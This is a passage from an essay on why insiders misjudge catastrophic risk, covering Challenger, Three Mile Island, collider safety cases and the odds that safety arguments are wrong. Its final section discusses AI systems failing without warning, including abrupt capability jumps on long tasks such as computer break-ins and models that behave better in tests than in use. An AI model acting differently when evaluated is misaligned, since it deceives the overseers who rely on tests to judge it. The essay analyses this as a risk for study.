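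Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its motors were ready to fly, but that the roles switched that night. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. No one could prove that it would work, either. When the data are inconclusive, the side that doesn't have to prove its case wins, so reversing the burden of proof was enough to reverse the recommendation without any new evidence about the rings.

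The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off, and it failed. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials responsible for the launch, had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

### Misconduct or mistake

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations at NASA and found that all of them had followed NASA's rules. She had been looking for an example of organisational misconduct, and the Commission's report seemed to supply one. She had started out believing the obvious explanation, that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knew the danger, broke the rules and gambled. She calls this the "amoral calculator" model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. After her discovery she started again, with over 122,000 pages of NASA documents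 and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

She found instead that people had come to accept departures from the design as normal, step by step, because nothing bad had followed. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found an anomaly, such as a scorched ring, analysed it and found a reason to think it tolerable. Managers formally accepted the risk, the shuttle flew and returned, and the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next anomaly. NASA began with a design that allowed no erosion. It then accepted erosion within a calculated limit, and later the complete failure of a primary ring, provided that the secondary ring held. Nobody ever had to decide whether to go from the first standard to the last in one step. A company that tests AI models could drift in the same way if it compared each model's misbehaviour with the previous model's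 instead of with a fixed limit.

The two explanations predict different evidence in the records. A manager who gambles knowingly would privately believe the joint is dangerous, hide his actions and break rules. A manager who has come to see the damage as normal would believe the joint is safe, write down his reasons, and accept the damage even when no deadline is near. Much of the evidence supports Vaughan's explanation. The waivers and analyses left a long paper trail, Weeks considered the boosters one of his smaller worries, and Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol.

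The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 followed the same pattern as the loss of Challenger 17 years earlier, which makes bad individuals a poor explanation. Foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how managers refused the engineers' request for satellite images of the damage because they regarded it as something to repair after landing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that a woman at a NASA lunch later told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

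Vaughan's account is less convincing about the night before the launch. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", and Boisjoly, who was in the room, felt they were under heavy pressure. Vaughan accepts that there was pressure, but thinks it had long since shaped what people at NASA regarded as an acceptable risk, so they could give in to it while sincerely believing they were right to launch. That seems right about Mulloy and Hardy, but it fits Lund less well, since he had recommended against the launch an hour earlier.

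### How a near miss passes for a success

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. The shuttle's 17th flight was one, because only a damaged backup ring held back the gas. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such events in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants included students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors. Everyone read about an unmanned space mission whose manager, short of time, had skipped investigating a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission simply succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the spacecraft. In the third, the spacecraft did not have that luck and was lost.

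Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure, even though he had made the same decisions in all three cases. An organisation that promotes people on this basis will reward those who skip investigations until bad luck leads to a failure.

Dillon and Tinsley also asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather or wait. Those who had heard that earlier drives in such weather had turned out well were more willing to go, although everyone was told the same odds of a breakdown. This resembles the finding that people take a gamble more often after watching it go well, even when they know the odds of a loss. Nobody in either experiment risked a real spacecraft or a career, and engineers who can examine a damaged ring have more evidence than participants reading a paragraph of text. But Richard Feynman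 saw the same reasoning in NASA's flight reviews, and told the Commission that it was "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each successful flight became a reason to lower the standard.

### Turner's incubation period

Twenty years before Vaughan, the British sociologist Barry Turner read the official inquiries into dozens of accidents and found that they seldom happened without warning. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an incubation period, often lasting several years, during which events accumulate that contradict an organisation's beliefs about a hazard. People overlook or misread these events, or different people each know about some of them and nobody puts them together. The period ends when something, usually the accident itself, makes the danger impossible to miss.

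One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Waste heaps there had slipped before, and in 1963 an engineer at the local council had written about the danger to the school. The National Coal Board, which owned the heap, had no policy for keeping such heaps stable. Turner thought that organisations often dismiss complaints like the council's because they assume outsiders understand the hazard less well. At Aberfan the outsiders were right, which gives some support to the claim that insiders can judge worse than outsiders. But Turner chose cases that had ended in disaster, and inquiries have no reason to look for complaints about heaps that never moved.

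The Challenger accident was sudden for Moore and Aldrich in this way. Aldrich testified that the booster managers did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the reports that came to his office. But not all insiders missed the danger. Boisjoly, who was also an insider, had predicted the failure six months before it happened. Someone who asked in January 1986 whether the boosters were safe would have received sincere reassurance from NASA's leadership but a warning from the engineers in Utah.

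### Why doubts stay private

Ebeling had come to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. When a member of the Commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

His reticence is common in much safer jobs. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Forty people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the reason is believable, because speaking up can hurt an employee immediately, whereas nobody will ever know if it prevented an accident.

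Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who could use it. Vaughan found this inside NASA, where separate groups tended to keep their knowledge to themselves, according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for hospital staff. Governments have also withheld warnings to protect public confidence. After a reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England in 1957, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report, partly because he feared it would shake trust in Britain's nuclear programme. It stayed secret for 30 years. The disease modellers who played down their doubts in front of policymakers had a similar but milder motive.

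Employees of AI companies have had unusually strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the usual whistleblower protections cover reports of crimes, whereas most of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

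Some of this has since changed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A Californian law in force since January 2026 bars the largest developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires them to set up an anonymous channel for these reports. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so an engineer in Ebeling's position might not be covered.

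These contracts and laws show what an employee stood to lose by speaking, but not how many had doubts and kept quiet. The public warnings of 2026 show that some were willing to speak. But if employees are penalised for voicing doubts and not for voicing confidence, the opinions heard outside a company will be more reassuring than those held inside it.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Warning signs are easier to recognise after an accident. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, sums up the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". The best evidence for that verdict is a comparison of flights with and without O-ring damage, which the managers did not make on the eve of the launch. They looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern. The Commission included the flights without damage, and found that damage had occurred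 on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The pattern is less clear than it looks. The comparison covers only the joints between the cases, and all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test in those joints. The Commission's records show that, of the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones and two of the 11 warm ones had damage in those joints. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones about one time in 90. But if we also count the nozzle joints, eight of the 11 warm flights had damage or signs of heat, and all four cold flights would be among the 12 affected ones by chance more than a third of the time.

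So a manager who looked at all the O-ring damage together could honestly have missed the effect of cold. But Thiokol had told NASA headquarters in August 1985 that the most critical problem was the lack of a good backup seal in the joints between the cases, so the right joints to count were already known. The warning existed at the time, though it looks clearer in hindsight than it was.

Complex machines produce anomalies all the time, and most are harmless. If one anomaly in 500 signals a disaster, an organisation that stops for every anomaly will make 499 unnecessary stops for each necessary one, and its staff will soon learn to ignore the alarm. NASA also had some reason to tolerate anomalies, because more than a thousand similar joints had flown on an older rocket, the Titan, without a failure.

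An organisation therefore needs a way of choosing which anomalies should stop work. One possible rule, based on the O-ring case, is to stop when a result contradicts the analysis that justified accepting earlier results. Under that rule, NASA could have kept flying after the 10th flight, when the damage was within the calculated limit, but would have had to stop after the 17th, when it was nearly twice the limit.

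Some organisations do heed small signs and keep working. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations because they did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor may halt a landing. Karl Weick and his colleagues retell the story of a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land ashore until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation. When a carrier is in trouble, the decision tends to move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, whereas at Thiokol it moved up to the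 managers when the engineers objected.

The Berkeley group chose its organisations for their good records, and a good record can be luck. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the command of American nuclear weapons, which had a record that looked excellent. He found a series of close calls, which officials had sometimes explained away. Carrier crews also find it easier to learn, because they launch and land aircraft so many times a day that a bad practice soon causes a small accident. An organisation guarding against a catastrophe that has never happened can't count on having a small accident first.

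## What a calculated risk leaves out

When accidents would be too harmful to learn from, an organisation can try to calculate how likely they are. The resulting probability is often tiny, sometimes one in a billion or less. But anyone who relies on such a figure is also trusting that the calculation contains no serious mistake, and serious mistakes are much more common than one in a billion.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

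Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Risk analysts estimate P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, which also includes the chance that the argument is wrong, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. P(not A) covers more than what risk analysts usually call model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether they chose the right model. It also covers mistakes in the calculation and in the theory behind the model.

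Suppose analysts put the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, so the reader's total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the analysts' figure. The total would be almost the same if the analysts had said one in a trillion.

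Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own method. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are right to revise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, and a 90 per cent chance that the original figure should stand, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. So even a reader who thinks they are probably wrong should multiply the original estimate by about 100.

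The chance of a flawed argument matters much less when the estimate is moderate. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Gary Marcus's reasoning about extinction is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 5 per cent, his estimate rises only from 3 per cent to 3.2. The same adjustment that raises very low estimates also lowers very high ones. Under the same two assumptions, Roman Yampolskiy's estimate falls from 99 per cent to about 90.

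Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is much more sensitive to the chance that his reasoning is wrong. If that chance is 1 per cent, the risk in the case where he is wrong must be below one in 100,000, or that case alone will push the total above his estimate. Someone could also believe the risk is that low, but that is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

### How often arguments are wrong

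Ord and colleagues start their estimate of P(not A) with retractions. About one in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also divide the possible errors into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The model can be too simple even if the theory is right. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Finally, someone can make a mistake in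 the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one error per 1,000 simple calculations. They start from hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, and choose a lower rate for risk analysts, who are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it.

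These rates are only rough guides to the reliability of a safety assessment. They come mostly from medicine, and many errors don't affect the conclusion. For example, about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, but mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A bridge may still stand even if an engineer made a mistake in proving that it would. When a safety argument fails, people should return to whatever they would have believed without it, but they can reasonably disagree about what to believe when nobody has tried the thing before.

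### Particle colliders

Their main test case is the particle collider, a machine that smashes particles together at very high energies. Some people feared that a collider might produce a particle that would turn the Earth into "strange matter", or a black hole that would swallow it.

For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, physicists calculated that the risk from strange matter was below one in 500 million per year. They relied on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

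The safety case did contain an important flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had not allowed for the fact that only survivors have a record to examine. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than before.

The argument about black holes changed more often. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, could make one under certain assumptions. CERN's physicists answered in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate by a process called Hawking radiation. A pioneer of that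 theory questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned a new analysis.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the new analysis in 2008. They argued that the black holes should evaporate, and that any that did not should keep an electric charge that would make their effects visible in nature. They also argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument is a backup in case the previous one is wrong. If three independent arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a million. But these arguments share some physics and were assembled by the same two people, so they could fail together.

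Before the LHC started, Ord and colleagues asked how certain the safety case would have to be. They assumed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

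Their conclusion seems too strong. A "flaw" could be anything from a misplaced decimal point to a mistake about gravity, and 0.15 per cent means that about one serious flaw in 670 hides a disaster that would end the world. That rate could easily be too high, but nobody can show that it is, so they were right to ask for more work. The LHC's years of safe operation don't settle the matter, because in one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios a black hole would take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

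CERN gave the public a much simpler account than this. Johnson reports that its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said officials were told to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, one of the laboratory's leading theorists, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". He may have been right about the physics, but a review whose conclusion is known in advance adds little to the evidence. CERN's partners had also shown how much expert reviewers can miss. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because of a basic design error that four engineering reviews had failed to catch.

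### Adding up the failures of a reactor

Colliders have never destroyed anything outside their own tunnels, so we can't check those calculations against an accident, as we can for nuclear reactors. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history of the project, says officials wanted to convince the public that such accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. He is almost certainly the Rasmussen whom Lennart Sjöberg later used as his example of a Promoter.

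Some of those involved had doubts from the start. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the commission: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a new regulator, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). No large commercial reactor in the US had melted its fuel, so Rasmussen's team could not count such accidents. They broke each possible accident into smaller failures for which they had data or could make an estimate.

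The team began with an event tree, which starts from an initial failure and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. That path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. To find out how often the cooling fails, they used a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back through the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. They then added up the probabilities of all the paths that ended in a meltdown.

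The total risk of a meltdown was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980. Reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, and by the rule of three, that record could not rule out a rate as high as one in 67 per reactor per year. The calculated rate was about 300 times lower, and that difference came entirely from the calculation.

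Rasmussen's team accepted that they could not prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. In the executive summary, which most people read instead of the full study, they estimated that non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear ones to kill large numbers of people.

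That comparison counted only people who died soon after an accident. According to the same summary, an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people soon afterward, but cause about 170 cancers a year for a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven specialists, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the group. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) supported the general method and called the study a substantial advance. But it concluded that the study "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its probabilities, that some of the statistics were wrong, and that outsiders could hardly follow the calculations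 well enough to check them.

Rasmussen's team tried to allow for common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several parts at once, but one of Lewis and colleagues' main criticisms was that the attempt was inadequate. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and needs only one. If each fails one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. But if one in ten of a pump's failures has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flood, both will fail about one time in 10,000. A calculation that assumes independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 100, even if the figures for the individual pumps were right.

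In 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation. The fire burned through the cables of several safety systems at once, and the operators improvised another way to cool the reactor. Lewis and colleagues doubted that fires contributed as little to the total risk as the study had claimed. But they also noted that the study gave no credit for people's ability to adapt during an accident, an omission that would overstate the risk.

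They could not say whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. This can be consistent with Ord and colleagues' claim that uncertainty pushes small estimates upwards. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one in 2,000, one in 20,000 or one in 200,000. The middle value is one in 20,000, but the average is about one in 5,400, because the highest rate raises the average much more than the lowest rate reduces it. Greater uncertainty can therefore raise the expected number of accidents even if nobody has found a bias in the estimate.

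Some people defended the figures. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimates were most likely 12 times too high. The company had worked on the original study, so it was partly defending itself. But it agreed with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty, and thought the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

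In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut itself down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, which the operators took to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

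By then large American reactors had run for a little over 300 reactor-years. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 1.5 per cent if the study's rate was right, and about 26 per cent if the true rate was one in 1,000. The accident favoured the higher rate by about 17 to 1. It also showed that the study had been too pessimistic about what would follow a meltdown. Rasmussen's team had assumed that a molten core would eventually break through the containment building, but at Three Mile Island the building held and little radioactivity escaped.

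President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. In its report that October, the Kemeny Commission (1979) found that after years of operation in which no member of the public seemed to have been hurt, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction." The commission thought this explained why the industry had not taken many of the steps that could have prevented the accident.

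The industry's confidence also affected what it worried about. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's work on system safety, testified that people there had thought of the operator as "a force for good". If operators could only help, leaving them out of a calculation was cautious. This assumption was roughly true at Browns Ferry but badly wrong at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found a persistent assumption that engineers could make a plant "people-proof", which led regulators to neglect training. Kemeny later recalled in MIT Technology Review that a man in charge of training had banned engineers from teaching the operators because the operators couldn't understand them.

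Kemeny said the commission had found severe problems with people and attitudes, but none that was incurable. He did not conclude that nuclear power was too dangerous to use.

The Three Mile Island accident also gave Rasmussen's team its best defence. The team had concluded that small coolant leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error all contributed heavily to the risk, and the accident involved all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident revived a method that had seemed finished for two months.

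So the study was more useful as a list of dangers than as a measure of the total risk, though the NRC had publicised the total and neglected the list. To find the most likely route to a meltdown, an analyst only needs to compare the routes correctly, and an error that affects every route equally cancels out. The total is affected by all the errors, and it also omits the risk from any route that nobody thought of.

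### When the experts agree

Another way to test a calculation is to ask several teams to do it separately. Sjöberg cites an exercise in which teams of experts estimated how likely technical failures were. Their first estimates differed by factors of up to 50, then converged after the teams saw each other's work.

Some of that convergence may have been progress, since one team might have noticed a valve that another had forgotten. But people also move towards their colleagues' estimates because they don't want to be the outlier, and a team with the right answer can be talked out of it. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 1,000 and the teams' first estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. If they all settle on one in 10,000, they are all wrong by a factor of ten. Their agreement also hides the original spread, which was the best available sign of how uncertain they should have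 been.

Only a comparison with actual failures could show whether the final estimates were better than the first ones. When there are no failures to count, the first estimates should at least stay in the report. Ord and colleagues recommend that people repeat a calculation independently, and that one team argue that there is a danger while another tries to assess the risk objectively.

### Accidents that nobody could list

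Even a team that makes no mistakes has to decide in advance what could go wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no team can do this. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. They also have tight coupling, meaning one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop the sequence.

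A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the rest carries on. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that a nuclear plant was both complex and tightly coupled, and that in such a system small failures would sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however well people ran it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system. Adding a safety device can make things worse, since it is one more part that can interact with the others. At Three Mile Island, for example, the valve that stuck open was there to protect the reactor.

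Critics often say that nobody can measure complexity or coupling well enough to test the theory. After any accident, an investigator can find interactions that nobody expected and call the system complex. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that even Perrow's leading example was an ordinary management failure. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues that the outcome could have been much worse at full power, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Hopkins is convincing about that accident. His objection leaves less evidence for Perrow's more general claim that people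 can't foresee every interaction, but it doesn't refute it.

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, describes a different limit. Engineers calculate failure rates using theories about how materials behave, and they can test those theories only under some conditions. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), he calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because of a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. No test had yet shown the belief to be wrong, so even a perfectly run organisation could have had the accident.

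His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 a large section of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. Boeing's engineers knew the aluminium skin could crack, but expected any crack to stop at the next reinforcing strip, where a small flap would open and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets joined up. The aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights, many of them short hops through salty air, and the engineers had not tested a fuselage that had aged this way.

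The main problem with Downer's example is that Boeing had warned airlines to inspect those joints, and the official investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance for missing the damage. A company could also call any embarrassing accident "epistemic" to escape blame. Downer could reply that inspectors look for the damage their theory predicts. Both accounts may be partly right, since better inspections might have saved an aircraft whose designers had misunderstood how it would fail.

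Perrow and Downer give reasons to think P(not A) is larger than the analysts suppose, but they can't say how often such accidents will happen, so they have no value to put in the formula. Their arguments also give more reason to doubt some technologies than others. Downer thinks airliners became safe because manufacturers changed designs slowly and learned from a long series of crashes. A technology that changes quickly, or whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe, can't become safe that way.

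### How likely a danger has to be

Even when nobody can calculate a small risk reliably, people have to decide which warnings to take seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, proposes that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before we should examine it. Hospitals already investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

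Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering". He argues that the two sides have different burdens of proof, without claiming that the fears are correct. Someone who wants the danger examined has to show only that it is plausible, whereas someone who wants to set it aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely. NASA's managers reversed these burdens on the night before the Challenger launch. As a rough standard, Price suggests that an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about one in 10 million.

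By coincidence, Ng also puts the risk from AI over a century at one in 10 million. If Ng is right, AI only just meets Price's standard. But Price asks whether people who dismiss the risk have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken, and even a small allowance for error would raise Ng's estimate.

The obvious objection is that tiny probabilities would then forbid everything. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless you give him your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if any probability counts when the stakes are high enough, you should hand it over. Ord and colleagues consider a similar case, in which someone worries that dropping a pencil will cause a catastrophe. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out.

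Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but says it doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The median of 10 per cent in AI Impacts' latest survey supports him. Ng could fairly reply that this assumes the point he disputes. Price also relies on experts to separate serious warnings from absurd ones, but if insiders judge these risks badly, they may also be bad at telling which warnings are serious.

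A better reply is that examining a danger costs much less than forbidding the activity. Suppose an inquiry costs $100 million and would have a 1 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe if the danger were real. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the inquiry is worth its cost as long as the danger has at least a one in 800,000 chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but they show that a low threshold can still exclude some dangers. The mugger's threat and the pencil fall well below it. Ng's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, one in 10 million, is also below it, so his estimate would matter a great deal if we could rely on it.

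Stopping AI altogether would sacrifice far more than an inquiry would, so it would need much stronger evidence. It could also create catastrophic risks, for example if a less careful country carried on alone or if a pandemic arrived that AI could have helped to stop. Under Price's principle, people must examine those dangers too.

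## How AI systems can fail without visible warning

An inquiry can find a danger in advance only if there is evidence of it. Engineers had examined burnt O-rings from earlier shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch, and a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant 18 months before one did at Three Mile Island. The fifth step of the argument from insider blindness is that some AI systems give less warning than there was in these cases. A model might gain a dangerous ability abruptly or behave better in tests than in use, or its developers might be wrong about the safeguards that contain it.

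### Small improvements and long tasks

Many tasks, including most break-ins to computer systems, succeed only if every step in a long series goes right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a k-step task with probability pᵏ.

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
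| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A researcher who sees a model's success rate on single steps rise from 95 to 99 per cent may think it has almost stopped improving, even though its success rate on 50-step tasks has risen from 8 to 61 per cent. Earlier, when the model got 90 per cent of steps right, it had a 60 per cent chance of failing every task in a test of 100 such tasks, so the test's designers could honestly have reported that it lacked the ability.

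The formula gives too low a success rate for models that notice and correct their mistakes. It also applies only to one model working alone and trying once. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each get 90 per cent of steps right, about five should complete the 50 steps, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If the agents can also pass their results to each other, none of them has to complete all 50 steps itself.

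Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with documenting over 100 such abilities. One was arithmetic learned from a few worked examples, which appeared in models with about 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring might only make the improvement look sudden. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly correct one, so scores stay flat and then shoot up, even though the probability that the model assigns to each correct piece of the answer rises smoothly with the model's size. The table shows the same effect.

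Some later work is about which abilities should count as emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a stricter definition, which counts only improvements that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use the word for any skill that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. It mentions an argument that the supposed jumps in ability come from a predictable improvement in how well larger models use the examples in a prompt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), however, reports abrupt changes even in very small models. If other teams confirm this, researchers will be able to study such changes with little compute.

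Schaeffer's reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because when harm depends on finishing the whole task, the exact-match score is the right measure of danger, and that score does jump. A thief who knows nine of the ten digits of a safe's combination still cannot open it. If Schaeffer is right, an analyst could predict the jump by measuring how reliably the model completes each step. But she would also have to know how many steps the harmful task needs, and a model may find a shorter route. If the model completes each step 95 per cent of the time, cutting the route from 50 steps to 20 raises its chance of success from 8 to 36 per cent.

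### What experts expected

Past forecasts give some idea of how often experts see such gains coming. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

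| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
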